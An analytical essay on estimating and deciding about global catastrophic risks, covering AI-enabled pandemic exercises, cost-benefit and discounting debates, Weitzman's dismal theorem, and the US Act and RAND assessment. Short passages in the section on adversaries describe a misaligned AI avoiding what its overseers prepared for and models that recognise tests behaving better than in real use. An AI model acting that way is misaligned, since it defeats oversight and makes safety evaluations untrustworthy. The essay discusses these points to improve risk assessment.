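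An insurance-based exercise would probably work best for disasters such as an AI-assisted attack that cuts off a region's electricity for a month. Insurers' customers would make claims, and a finance ministry could use a cost estimate in billions of dollars. The exercise would probably work less well for a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, because many insurers would be bankrupt and their policies would cover only a small part of the harm.

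### What the Munich exercises can show

Other organisations write detailed scenarios without estimating their likelihood. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, ran a tabletop exercise with the Munich Security Conference. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond as a fictional emergency unfolds. In this scenario, which O’Prey and Teran describe in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, an extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that infects more than 850 million people and kills 60 million.

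An exercise of this kind tests preparedness and is not evidence of how likely the event is. The organisers choose the death toll in advance, so a change in the toll from one exercise to the next doesn't show a change in the danger. NTI reports that the fictional virus killed more than 50 million people in the 2020 exercise and that the toll in the 2022 exercise was more than 120 million. The toll in 2025 was half that of 2022.

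Euronews (2025) reports that the 14 experts who took part found the scenario "deeply concerning and worthy of near-term action to prevent". O'Prey and Teran describe it as a plausible near-term risk. These judgements deserve some weight, but "plausible" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in 10,000, and the experts had just been discussing a vivid account of the event.

The more useful findings concern the response. The experts concluded that existing security arrangements could not deal with AI-enabled biological threats, and that governments had no official international forum for assessing them together. Governments can act on these findings without agreeing on a probability. British officials learned similar lessons from their 2016 influenza exercise but did too little about them.

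Even these scenarios are well below the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. The 2025 scenario kills about 0.7% of the world's population, and the 2022 scenario about 1.5%. Participants might have reached different conclusions in a scenario with 800 million deaths, because many of the officials and health workers who would carry out their plans would be dead or ill.

### Adversaries, rapid change and secrecy

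Unlike a reactor pump, an attacker can study the safety measures and find a way around them. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success by one route and 8% by another, and chooses the better one. If a safeguard cuts the first chance to 1%, the attacker switches to the second route, and the risk falls only from 10% to 8%. A model that assumed the attacker would keep to the first route would put the remaining risk at 1%. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models describe a single likely attack against a fixed defence. Analysts could instead simulate attackers and defenders who respond to each other, but they would need many more assumptions about how both behave.

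An AI system could adapt in the same way. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, might avoid whatever its overseers have prepared for and choose something they have not imagined. If so, preparing for a published scenario could make that scenario less likely but reduce the total risk by less than the model predicts.

AI abilities can also change faster than officials update their assessments. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that the length of the tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every few months. The tasks mostly involve software, and their length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. The risk may not grow at the same rate, but an estimate of what an attacker can do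 with AI could be badly out of date by the next edition of a national register.

The experts at the workshop generally agreed that updates should follow certain events as well as a regular schedule. These events would include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, and the failure of a central assumption. Analysts would have to write down the assumption behind each number and keep checking whether it still holds. The experts doubted that the field has enough money and staff to keep up.

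Analysts often rely on tests of AI models for their estimates, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. Workshop participants raised this concern, and some models have stated during tests that they might be being tested. Such statements make good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence for the step in which a system either follows its instructions or works around them, although they don't show that the models behaved differently as a result.

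Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to correct any of these errors. It is meant to avoid helping attackers, and Carpenter and colleagues add that some scenarios should also stay hidden from AI systems. Future models could learn from whatever officials put online, which weakens the argument that governments can safely publish more about loss of control because there is no attacker to inform.

Jackson and colleagues propose sharing information in tiers. The public would see the general findings, while trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and numbers. This is better than complete secrecy because some independent experts could check the work, but ordinary readers would still have to trust those experts. Participants also suggested legal protection for developers who report a danger in good faith before they have fixed it.

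### Checking a model before the disaster

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as an insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, and the model is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop brought together 22 experts, consider validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Several of them helped design the methods they discuss, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

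One suggestion is to test parts of a model. A controlled trial can measure how much AI helps novices with one stage of an attack, and analysts can compare the result with the figure they assumed. A laboratory trial with 153 novices did this for one step towards a biological attack. Researchers can't run a similar trial for the later steps, such as government efforts to contain a worldwide outbreak.

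Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the estimate. If doubling the assumed number of attackers hardly affects it but doubling the chance that safeguards fail changes it greatly, they know to look for better evidence about the safeguards. This method only tests inputs already in the model, so the model may still leave out the most important route to disaster.

Analysts have not even settled on which kind of model to use. The most developed models cover cyber attacks, for which there is a widely used catalogue of the steps attackers take. According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent exists for biological weapons or loss of control. Some teams have saved money by asking language models to play the part of experts, and the resulting estimates are sometimes close to those of human experts. But the human experts may also be wrong, and it is awkward to rely on AI systems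 to judge how dangerous AI systems are.

The workshop participants expected to need several models built on different assumptions, as in climate science. Two models might put the annual damage from AI-assisted attacks at $1 billion and $50 billion, yet both show that screening orders of genetic material would prevent more harm than training hospital staff. A government could then decide which measure to fund first, but it would still not know how much to spend on the two together or where to place the risk on a national risk matrix.

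## Decision rules for small chances of very large losses

A government that cannot say how likely a catastrophe is must still decide whether to pay for protection against it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an engineered pathogen will kill seven million people in Britain, about a tenth of the population, over the next ten years. The government could cut that chance to 0.05% by spending £2 billion on screening orders of synthetic genetic material and detecting outbreaks early. These invented numbers illustrate how differently the rules for such choices can work.

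A low probability alone is not a reason to refuse to act on a risk. Quiggin (2018) points out in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the UN's climate panel uses "extremely unlikely" for outcomes with a chance of 5% or less. Most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are at least that unlikely in any one year.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

The programme saves 0.05% × 7 million = 3,500 lives on average. To compare this with the cost, officials need a value for preventing one death, which economists usually derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay £200 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. At that value the programme is worth £7 billion, and officials should buy it. If the chance of the pandemic were only 0.01%, the programme would be worth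 £700 million and they should refuse. The programme breaks even if the chance is about 1 in 3,500 over the ten years.

The American judge Richard Posner was one of the first to propose this method for global catastrophes, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), he thought it useful even when the probabilities are little better than informed speculation.

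Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to the US government. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates to put the chance of at least one such catastrophe in the next decade at about 1.85%. They list measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccine research, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, and research on AI safety.

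| | Cautious figures | Preferred figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 | About 917,000 |
| Value of preventing one death | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit in today's money | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |

On the cautious figures, about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The measures are therefore worth their cost even if we give no weight to future generations or people in other countries.

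That conclusion depends on the 0.1-point cut, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit what we know and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the figure easier to picture but is not evidence for it. If only living Americans are counted, the measures break even at a cut of about 0.08 points, which leaves little room for error. If the chance of catastrophe were a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, the measures would have to remove more than half of it to achieve a 0.1-point cut.

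A package can also pass the test when some of its parts would fail. About 94% of Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs are for biological risks, including $122 billion for the wastewater network. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the cautious figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 50,000. Either the AI spending or the network could be worthwhile without the other, so a government would need a separate estimate for each.

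### When future generations count

Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations partly because including them could justify almost any sacrifice. A government that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the chance of extinction. They think voters would reject such a policy, and that following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

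Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) illustrate the difference in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring health systems everywhere up to international standards, assuming this would cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons by 1%. They divided the cost by the number of years of life it would save on average. They drew estimates of the probability of extinction from three sources: an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, a calculation based on research with dangerous pathogens, and an extrapolation from past attacks and wars.

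| Source of the probability | Cost per year of life, future generations counted | With a 1% discount rate | With a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13–$5 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Pathogen research | $31–$1,600 | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | $18–$50 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

The first column is based on the assumption that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 years of life, because ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years. On that assumption, the cost per year of life saved is extremely low under every estimate of the risk. Discounting removes nearly all of those distant lives from the calculation, and then only the survey estimate gives a cost below $100,000, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie take as a reasonable price for a year of healthy life in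 a rich country. They call the survey answers highly subjective and probably unreliable.

So their case to a government that cares mainly about living people rests on their weakest source. But it also omits a large benefit to those people. Their comparison covers attacks that kill up to 100,000 people and complete extinction, but not pandemics that kill hundreds of millions and leave survivors. Better health systems would presumably prevent some of those pandemics too.

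### Discounting over 50 years

Suppose the £2 billion programme protects people 50 years from now instead of in the next decade. It would still save 3,500 lives on average, worth £7 billion at that time.

| Yearly discount rate | Value today | Worth £2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £7 billion | Yes |
| 1% | £4.3 billion | Yes |
| 3% | £1.6 billion | No |
| 7% | £0.24 billion | No |

The decision changes at a rate of about 2.5%, although nothing about the pathogen has changed.

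Health can be discounted without assuming that later lives matter less. Claxton, Asaria and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies*, base the case for discounting health on the interest that money can earn or save. A government could invest the £2 billion, or borrow less, and buy more health care later. They also warn against hiding several assumptions in a single rate. For example, if people become richer and will pay 1.5% more each year to avoid the same risk, the benefit at a 3% discount rate rises from £1.6 billion to about £3.4 billion, which again exceeds the programme's cost. They recommend reporting costs and effects year by year, so that readers can try other assumptions.

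*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* uses a discount rate of zero in its main analysis. It argues that all lives should count equally, whenever people live, and that rates of 3% to 8% give almost no weight to human survival over thousands of years. This ethical argument doesn't answer the point about investment, which holds even if all lives count equally. But the investment argument assumes that a working economy will still exist to pay the returns. A fund that has grown for 50 years would be of little use to people whose hospitals and factories have stopped working, and of no use after extinction.

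### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis can break down if the possible losses have no limit, as Martin Weitzman showed with his dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under his assumptions, people today would give up an infinite amount to guarantee one extra unit of consumption for people in the distant future, whom a disaster might have left with very little.

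The theorem needs three main assumptions. The first is that disasters can push consumption arbitrarily close to zero. The second is that an extra pound becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer. The third is that analysts have to estimate how widely outcomes are spread from limited data, without strong prior knowledge that rules out a very large spread.

The third assumption produces the fat tail. If analysts knew the spread, they might describe consumption growth with a bell curve, on which extreme losses are so rare that the average stays finite. Because they don't know it, they have to allow for a larger spread than the data suggest. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much fatter tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin enough to keep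 the average finite.

In his numerical examples, Weitzman assumes that an extra pound is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Compare a disaster that halves consumption ten times, leaving about a thousandth of it, with one that halves it 20 times, leaving about a millionth. Under one typical Student's t distribution, outcomes at least as bad as the second are only 16 times rarer than outcomes at least as bad as the first, but an extra pound is worth about a million times as much after the second. Each further ten halvings therefore add more to the average value of an extra pound than the ten before, so the average is infinite.

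If the theorem applied to the £2 billion programme, officials should fund it at almost any price. The same would be true of every other programme that slightly reduces an unlimited danger, so officials could not use the theorem to choose between such programmes.

### What a cap on losses changes

Weitzman made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he linked to how much a society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If that value is 100 times a person's current consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra pound is worth up to 10,000 times what it is worth today. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra pound is worth up to a million times as much as today. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up at the minimum then adds today's value of a pound to the average in the first case, and 100 times that in the second. Weitzman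 concluded that the problem remains, because the finite answer depends on a minimum that nobody knows how to set.

The British example has the same weakness. At £2 million per death, seven million deaths amount to a loss of £14 trillion. If officials capped the loss counted for any disaster at one year's national income, about £3 trillion, halving the 0.1% chance would be worth only £1.5 billion, and they would reject the programme.

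A cap can reverse the usual advice to spend more on fat-tailed hazards. If every loss beyond the cap counts the same, the decision depends on the chance of reaching the cap, not on how far losses could exceed it. A thin-tailed hazard with many fairly bad outcomes can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one with a few extreme outcomes.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted that the theorem follows from its assumptions but doubted that the assumptions hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected that a society with the preferences Weitzman assumes would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

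Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail makes the average infinite only if risk aversion is high enough. In his simplified version, the number economists use for risk aversion must be at least one more than the tail exponent. He examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found exponents of roughly 3.7 to 4.5. For falls of more than 70%, the exponent was about 2.4, which would still require a risk aversion of about 3.4, compared with the 2 used in Weitzman's examples.

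These data are weak evidence about a global catastrophe. They cover countries that could trade with neighbours and receive aid while they recovered, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Weitzman's argument is about outcomes worse than any on record, and past data cannot rule those out.

Another of Nordhaus's objections, that the theorem includes no policies, matters more to officials. If nothing a government can afford would prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes are the same whether or not it acts, so they shouldn't affect its decision. The £2 billion programme should get credit only for the pandemics it would stop.

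Nordhaus suggests checking whether a decision changes as planners include rarer events. His example is how far from a geological fault people should be allowed to build. Planners first consider earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then add those with a 0.1% chance, a 0.01% chance and so on. If the safe distance stops changing, they can ignore anything rarer. If it settles slowly, the rarer earthquakes matter but the analysis still works. If it keeps growing, they face the problem Weitzman described. Officials could do the same with a pandemic scenario by raising the death toll in steps, provided they had a probability estimate for each step.

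Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer in their views than their dispute suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, agreed that extreme events need careful analysis and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

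### Precaution and regret

Some rules do not need a single probability. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the general idea that governments should act against any possible harm, because precautions also cause harm, so the principle would forbid them too. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he defended a narrower principle, under which governments should pay attention to catastrophic risks even when they are unlikely, and should spend somewhat more than the expected loss, as people do when they buy insurance. Where nobody can estimate the probabilities, he argued, governments may have reason to choose the option with the least bad worst case, if it does not cost too much.

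To use this principle, officials would have to describe the worst case under each option, including doing nothing, and estimate what each precaution would cost. The British register has scenarios for risks but not for the measures against them. Followed strictly, the rule about worst cases also leads to the odd conclusion that officials should reject the £2 billion programme. The programme halves the chance of the pandemic but doesn't remove it, so the worst case with the programme is seven million deaths and £2 billion spent, which is slightly worse than without it. The rule therefore favours measures that make a disaster less severe, such as stockpiles, over measures that only make it less likely.

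Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, handles prevention better. Regret is the difference between what a decision achieved and what the best decision would have achieved in the same circumstances. Officials who use the rule find the largest possible regret for each option and choose the option with the smallest.

| | No pandemic, or one the programme couldn't stop | A pandemic the programme would have stopped |
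|---|---|---|
| Regret from paying | £2 billion | None |
| Regret from not paying | None | About £14 trillion |

The largest regret from paying is £2 billion, so under this rule officials should pay. The rule requires only a list of possible futures and the cost of each, which makes it attractive for loss of control of AI. But it would recommend the programme at any price below £7 trillion, more than twice Britain's annual income, even if the chance of the pandemic were one in a billion. Whoever writes the list also has great power over the decision, since adding one far-fetched future can change it.

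### Robust decisions and stress tests

Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, looks for an option that works tolerably well under many forecasts rather than the best option under one. Analysts run a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions, find the conditions under which a plan fails, and try to improve the plan. The table shows a very small version for the £2 billion programme.

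| Chance of the pandemic over ten years | Value if the programme cuts it by half | Value if it cuts it by a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £70 billion | £7 billion |
| 0.1% | £7 billion | £0.7 billion |
| 0.01% | £0.7 billion | £0.07 billion |

Officials who disagree about the probability can use the table to see when their disagreement matters. The programme is worth buying at 1% even if it is weak, but not at 0.01% even if it is strong. Officials could also redesign the programme so that it is worth buying in more of the table's cases, for example by choosing detection methods that also work for natural diseases.

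Shulman and Thornley make an argument of this kind. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. If such pandemics come once a century, that would reduce the risk by a fifth. They expect their pandemic measures to reduce it by at least that much and to cost less than $32 billion a year. A government could accept this argument without any view on engineered pathogens. The argument is less useful for AI, because many AI safeguards can't be justified by pointing to a familiar disaster.

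An official assessment would have to publish ranges and the model behind them instead of a single point on a grid. Analysts still choose the ranges, however, and when no plan does well in every future, officials must again ask which futures are more likely.

A stress test examines whether an institution would survive a specified disaster. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have regularly tested whether large banks could keep lending through a deep recession, without having to estimate how likely the recession is. A government could similarly test whether water, food and electricity supplies would continue during a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population. It could also start with the failure of every hospital's computer systems and work backwards to identify which AI incidents could cause it.

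To use stress tests, the assessment would need a scenario, a standard for passing and someone with the power to demand that weaknesses be fixed. Without that power, a failed test may lead to little action, as happened after Britain's 2016 influenza exercise. Officials would also learn little about prevention from stress tests, and would still have to decide how severe to make them. If they choose a test that the country can pass at reasonable cost, they repeat the mistake of planning for the worst case that the health service could handle.

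### Limits on tolerable risk

Safety engineers often draw a graph with the number of deaths along the bottom and the yearly chance of an accident killing at least that many people up the side. A regulator draws a sloping line across it and treats anything above the line as intolerable. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the chance of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites are stricter about large accidents, cutting the acceptable chance a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths.

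This format would correct one fault in the British risk matrix, because assessors would have to give separate chances for 1,000, 100,000 and seven million deaths. But the limits become extreme when they are applied to losses much larger than the accidents they were meant for. If the acceptable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the British limit for seven million deaths is about 1 in 700 million a year. The pandemic in the example has a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 20,000 with the programme, so it is intolerable either way. Extending the Dutch line gives a limit of about 1 in 49 quadrillion a year, and no analysis could show that any activity meets it.

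A regulator can close a chemical plant that exceeds the limit, but governments have no equivalent way to eliminate the risk of an engineered pandemic. The limit also doesn't show whether halving that risk is worth £2 billion. Limits may suit decisions about whether to license a particular laboratory or AI system, because the regulator can refuse. Even then, the applicant would have to estimate a very small probability, and such estimates are prone to error.

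### When tiny probabilities take over

Suppose the government could instead spend the £2 billion on a project that would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 10^16 future years of life, this project would save ten million years of life on average. The pathogen programme saves 3,500 lives, or 175,000 years of life at their rate of 50 years per person. The extinction project therefore saves about 57 times as many years of life, although nobody could ever check whether it really cut the risk by one in a billion.

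Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger takes Pascal's wallet by promising him an enormous magical reward. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that much work on existential risk is vulnerable to this problem. The usual reply is that the risk from AI is too large to count as tiny, but they say this avoids the question of what to do about risks that are tiny or speculative. They suggest that researchers could apply a simple plausibility threshold. Someone would still have to estimate the probability first, as with the British minimum likelihood.

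Counting only living people gives more protection. On average, the extinction project would save 0.07 of Britain's about 70 million inhabitants, so officials could reject it without arguing about the stranger's honesty. Shulman and Thornley's approach is therefore much less vulnerable to this objection than arguments about the far future. Ordinary exaggeration can still distort it, since a claimed 1% chance of seven million deaths can take priority over a well-measured risk of a few thousand.

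### Dangerous precautions and contested values

Precautions can also cause deaths. If the screening programme delayed research on vaccines and medicines enough to cause 4,000 deaths, it would do more harm than good, because it prevents only 3,500 on average. An assessment that counted deaths from the pandemic but not from the delay would lead officials to the wrong decision.

Cremer and Kemp are more worried about political harm. Governments have often used emergencies to gain powers that they then kept, and the threat of human extinction would be the most powerful excuse for doing so. They cite the secrecy around American nuclear weapons and the president's sole authority to launch them. They also criticise Nick Bostrom's discussion of a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a catastrophic technology. Some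 readers take this as a thought experiment, but they reply that Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications.

They cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is suggestive, but governments with such powers may differ in other ways that affect how many people die. The study is also weak evidence about milder measures such as screening genetic material.

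They also worry that definitions can hide moral choices. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never reach advanced technology. Many people would call that a success. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having, and putting proposed policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

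This criticism is much weaker against a national assessment that estimates how many people a pandemic would kill. But the value placed on a life, the discount rate and the decision to ignore foreigners are also moral choices. Officials could show how these choices affect the result by publishing results for several alternatives.

Kemp also thinks researchers should study extreme outcomes more. In 2022, he and ten colleagues called for more research on catastrophic warming in an article, "Climate Endgame". Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie responded that scientists should neither understate nor overstate such risks. They said many studies already used high-emission scenarios, and warned that talk of extreme risks could justify dangerous policies.

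In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered that high emissions and catastrophe are different things, because moderate warming could be disastrous if societies proved fragile or responded badly. They listed five factors, from emissions to human responses, and calculated that if each has a 1% chance of a catastrophic outcome, the chance of catastrophe is about 5%. That holds if any one of the five is enough. If all five had to go wrong together, and were independent, the chance would be one in ten billion. The example shows how much the result depends on the model's structure, but it is not an estimate of the danger.

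On the political risk, Kemp and colleagues replied that research on nuclear winter had strengthened campaigns for disarmament, not dictatorship, and that false reassurance can also lead to dangerous policies. One favourable example isn't enough to predict how governments would react to a forecast of AI catastrophe, but it is a reason not to keep such forecasts secret, because campaigners could use the nuclear winter research only after scientists had published it.

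## Official assessments that have included these risks

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which orders the government to assess the dangers that most national assessments leave out. Under the original bill, described in *Senate Report 117-254*, a committee of several agencies would have estimated how likely each danger was, then reported on whether the government's plans for keeping itself running were adequate. The final Act gave the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the federal response to disasters.

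### What Congress asked for

The law, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022), requires the two officials to work with senior people from across the government, including the FBI, NASA and the Treasury. No single department has to understand every hazard, whereas in Britain the owner of a risk must understand that risk. But Congress gave the Secretary no new powers except to coordinate the work.

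The first report to Congress was due within a year. Under the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* provisions on its contents, it had to include:

- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- similar estimates for the most concerning threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
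- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why.

Congress applied the feasibility condition to estimates of the individual threats but not to the estimate of the total. This is odd, because the total is hard to estimate without estimates of the individual threats.

Congress also ordered a response strategy, as an annex to each of the federal government's operational plans for disasters. The officials who write it must assume that disasters have destroyed or shut down several levels of critical infrastructure, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. These conditions exceed what the normal response can handle, whereas British officials choose a worst case that planners can manage. American officials can write such a strategy without agreeing on how likely any particular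 disaster is.

### Where RAND gave probabilities

The department and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for the government. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates the assessment's publication to around the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They reviewed published research and did not use secret information. The Act refers to threats from "emerging technologies" in general. They narrowed this category to AI and treated synthetic biology as a possible cause of pandemics.

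Their scale for deaths starts at "millions or fewer" and ends at "billions or more". A disaster that killed 2,000 people, which would get Britain's top score for deaths, falls in their lowest band. They also assessed damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, which includes people's control over their surroundings. A gradual loss of control to AI could be severe on this measure even if it killed nobody.

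The table shows the likelihoods in their summary. The last column converts them to the 30 years that Congress specified, assuming a constant rate.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet that devastates a city | Once in about 100 years | 26% |
| Asteroid or comet that devastates a country | Once in about 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid or comet that devastates the world | Once in about 10 million years | 0.0003% |
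| Supervolcano eruption | Once in about 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% this century | Negligible to about 38% |
| Warming above 4°C | Under 1% | No period given |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | – |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | – |

The most precise figures are for natural hazards, which leave physical traces and do not depend on human decisions. Willis and colleagues expect these hazards to stay constant or become less dangerous. An asteroid that could devastate a country is right at the British threshold that Hilton described, which is consistent with Hargreaves's view that a large meteor strike is a borderline case.

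### Why RAND declined to give others

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not making probabilities their main result. First, the evidence on several of the hazards is sparse. They doubted that structured questioning of experts would help with very new or poorly understood risks, and said they would have little confidence in a probability from any source. Second, they thought a single scale would obscure more than it clarified, because the processes behind a volcanic eruption and an AI catastrophe are so different.

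RAND described how each disaster might unfold, its effects, how people could intervene and how good the evidence is. Like a causal model, these descriptions let officials see which steps researchers understand, but they do not end in a number that a reader could mistake for a measurement.

The drawback is that a minister can't use the result to compare the risk from AI with that from a supervolcano. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 forecasting tournament implies about a 0.15% chance of extinction from AI over 30 years, and the AI experts' median implies about 1.2%. Even the lower figure is close to RAND's estimate of the chance of a supervolcano eruption, which many people would probably survive. The AI figures rest on personal judgement and the volcanic one on geology, so they deserve very different levels of trust. But giving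 readers both, with that warning, would tell them more than just calling the AI risk "deeply uncertain".

RAND also seems not to have met Congress's first requirement, an estimate of the total risk. Willis and colleagues do not include it in their list of the tasks they took on from the Act. Leaving it out was at least consistent with their view of the evidence.

Their main chart plots the geographic extent of the consequences on one axis and the quality of the evidence on the other, where a British official would put likelihood. A reader could easily mistake poor evidence for a small danger. Willis and colleagues warn against a similar mistake when they discuss confidence ratings. They explain that low confidence means the current understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low.

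### What RAND concluded about AI and engineered pathogens

Willis and colleagues found that AI could make other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. It could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might leave people unable to direct their own future. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of how likely or severe these outcomes are. They think the likelihood depends heavily on human decisions about safety, so a forecast could become outdated when a government or company changes its policy.

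Their options for reducing the risk include pausing AI development until safety protocols are in place, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release and being able to undo changes to them. They do not recommend a pause.

The AI assessment is weakest on what to do after a disaster. Willis and colleagues suggest stocks of food and medicine for nuclear war, but they call response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. Yet they also say that AI could disrupt infrastructure or help to cause a pandemic, and they list recovery measures for pandemics. People who lose electricity need water and food whether or not AI caused the failure. The omission matters because FEMA, which helped to commission the work, is mainly responsible for response.

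Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for assessing pandemics caused by laboratory accidents or deliberately engineered pathogens. Their chart lists natural and intentional pandemics separately, which improves on the British register's single pandemic entry. But they don't estimate how much more likely one is than the other, so an official could not use the assessment to divide a budget between, for example, monitoring wildlife and screening orders of genetic material.

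### A rising risk and five recommendations

Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. They attribute this to new technology, weak international coordination, a lack of progress in human development, and the way hazards affect one another.

A report can sometimes conclude that total risk is rising without estimating it. If four risks rise and two stay the same, the total rises, however large each one is. The conclusion therefore depends on whether Willis and colleagues are right about the direction of each risk. They were least sure about AI and could not determine the size of the change in its risk with any confidence.

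They recommended that the United States and other countries use comprehensive assessments to manage these risks, fund a coordinated research programme, expand international cooperation, and make plans where there is adequate evidence. Following only the advice on plans would delay planning for AI and engineered pathogens, the two areas where they found the least evidence. Their fifth recommendation, to adapt planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, partly corrects this. They do not specify in the recommendation on plans how much evidence is adequate, so a department that did not want to pay for a plan could say it was still waiting for evidence.

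Willis and colleagues also considered the objection that worrying about AI catastrophe takes attention away from harm AI already does, such as invasions of privacy. They looked for policies that people with different ethical views could support, such as making communities healthier and better prepared for both ordinary and extreme disasters. But such policies do little to prevent an AI system from escaping control or an attacker from making a virus.

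### What followed in the United States

Congress set a deadline for the assessment but not for the response strategy. Under the U.S. Code, FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding it to the federal plans, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Neither deadline starts until the strategy is added to the plans, so officials could delay everything after the assessment without missing a deadline.

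It is not publicly clear whether officials have written the strategy. FEMA is running a large national exercise that began in April 2026 and will end in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). Participants will practise coordinating the response to the consequences of an emergency affecting critical infrastructure. Legis1, a website that covers legislation, describes the emergency as a major cyber incident.

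A cyber attack that shut down power, water and communications would fit the assumptions in the Act. But FEMA holds national exercises every two years under an older law, so choosing this subject is not evidence that it is carrying out the Act. Legis1 also reports that the results of these exercises are not public. In 2020, government auditors found that FEMA had no formal way to track the lessons from exercises or whether anyone had acted on them. The department agreed to fix this and set up a programme to do so. Without such follow-up, an exercise may change little, as happened in Britain after 2016.

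The next assessment is due at the end of 2033. If officials wait until then to update RAND's account of AI, it will be nine years old. Ten years is far too long between assessments of AI, though it may be a sensible interval for supervolcanoes.

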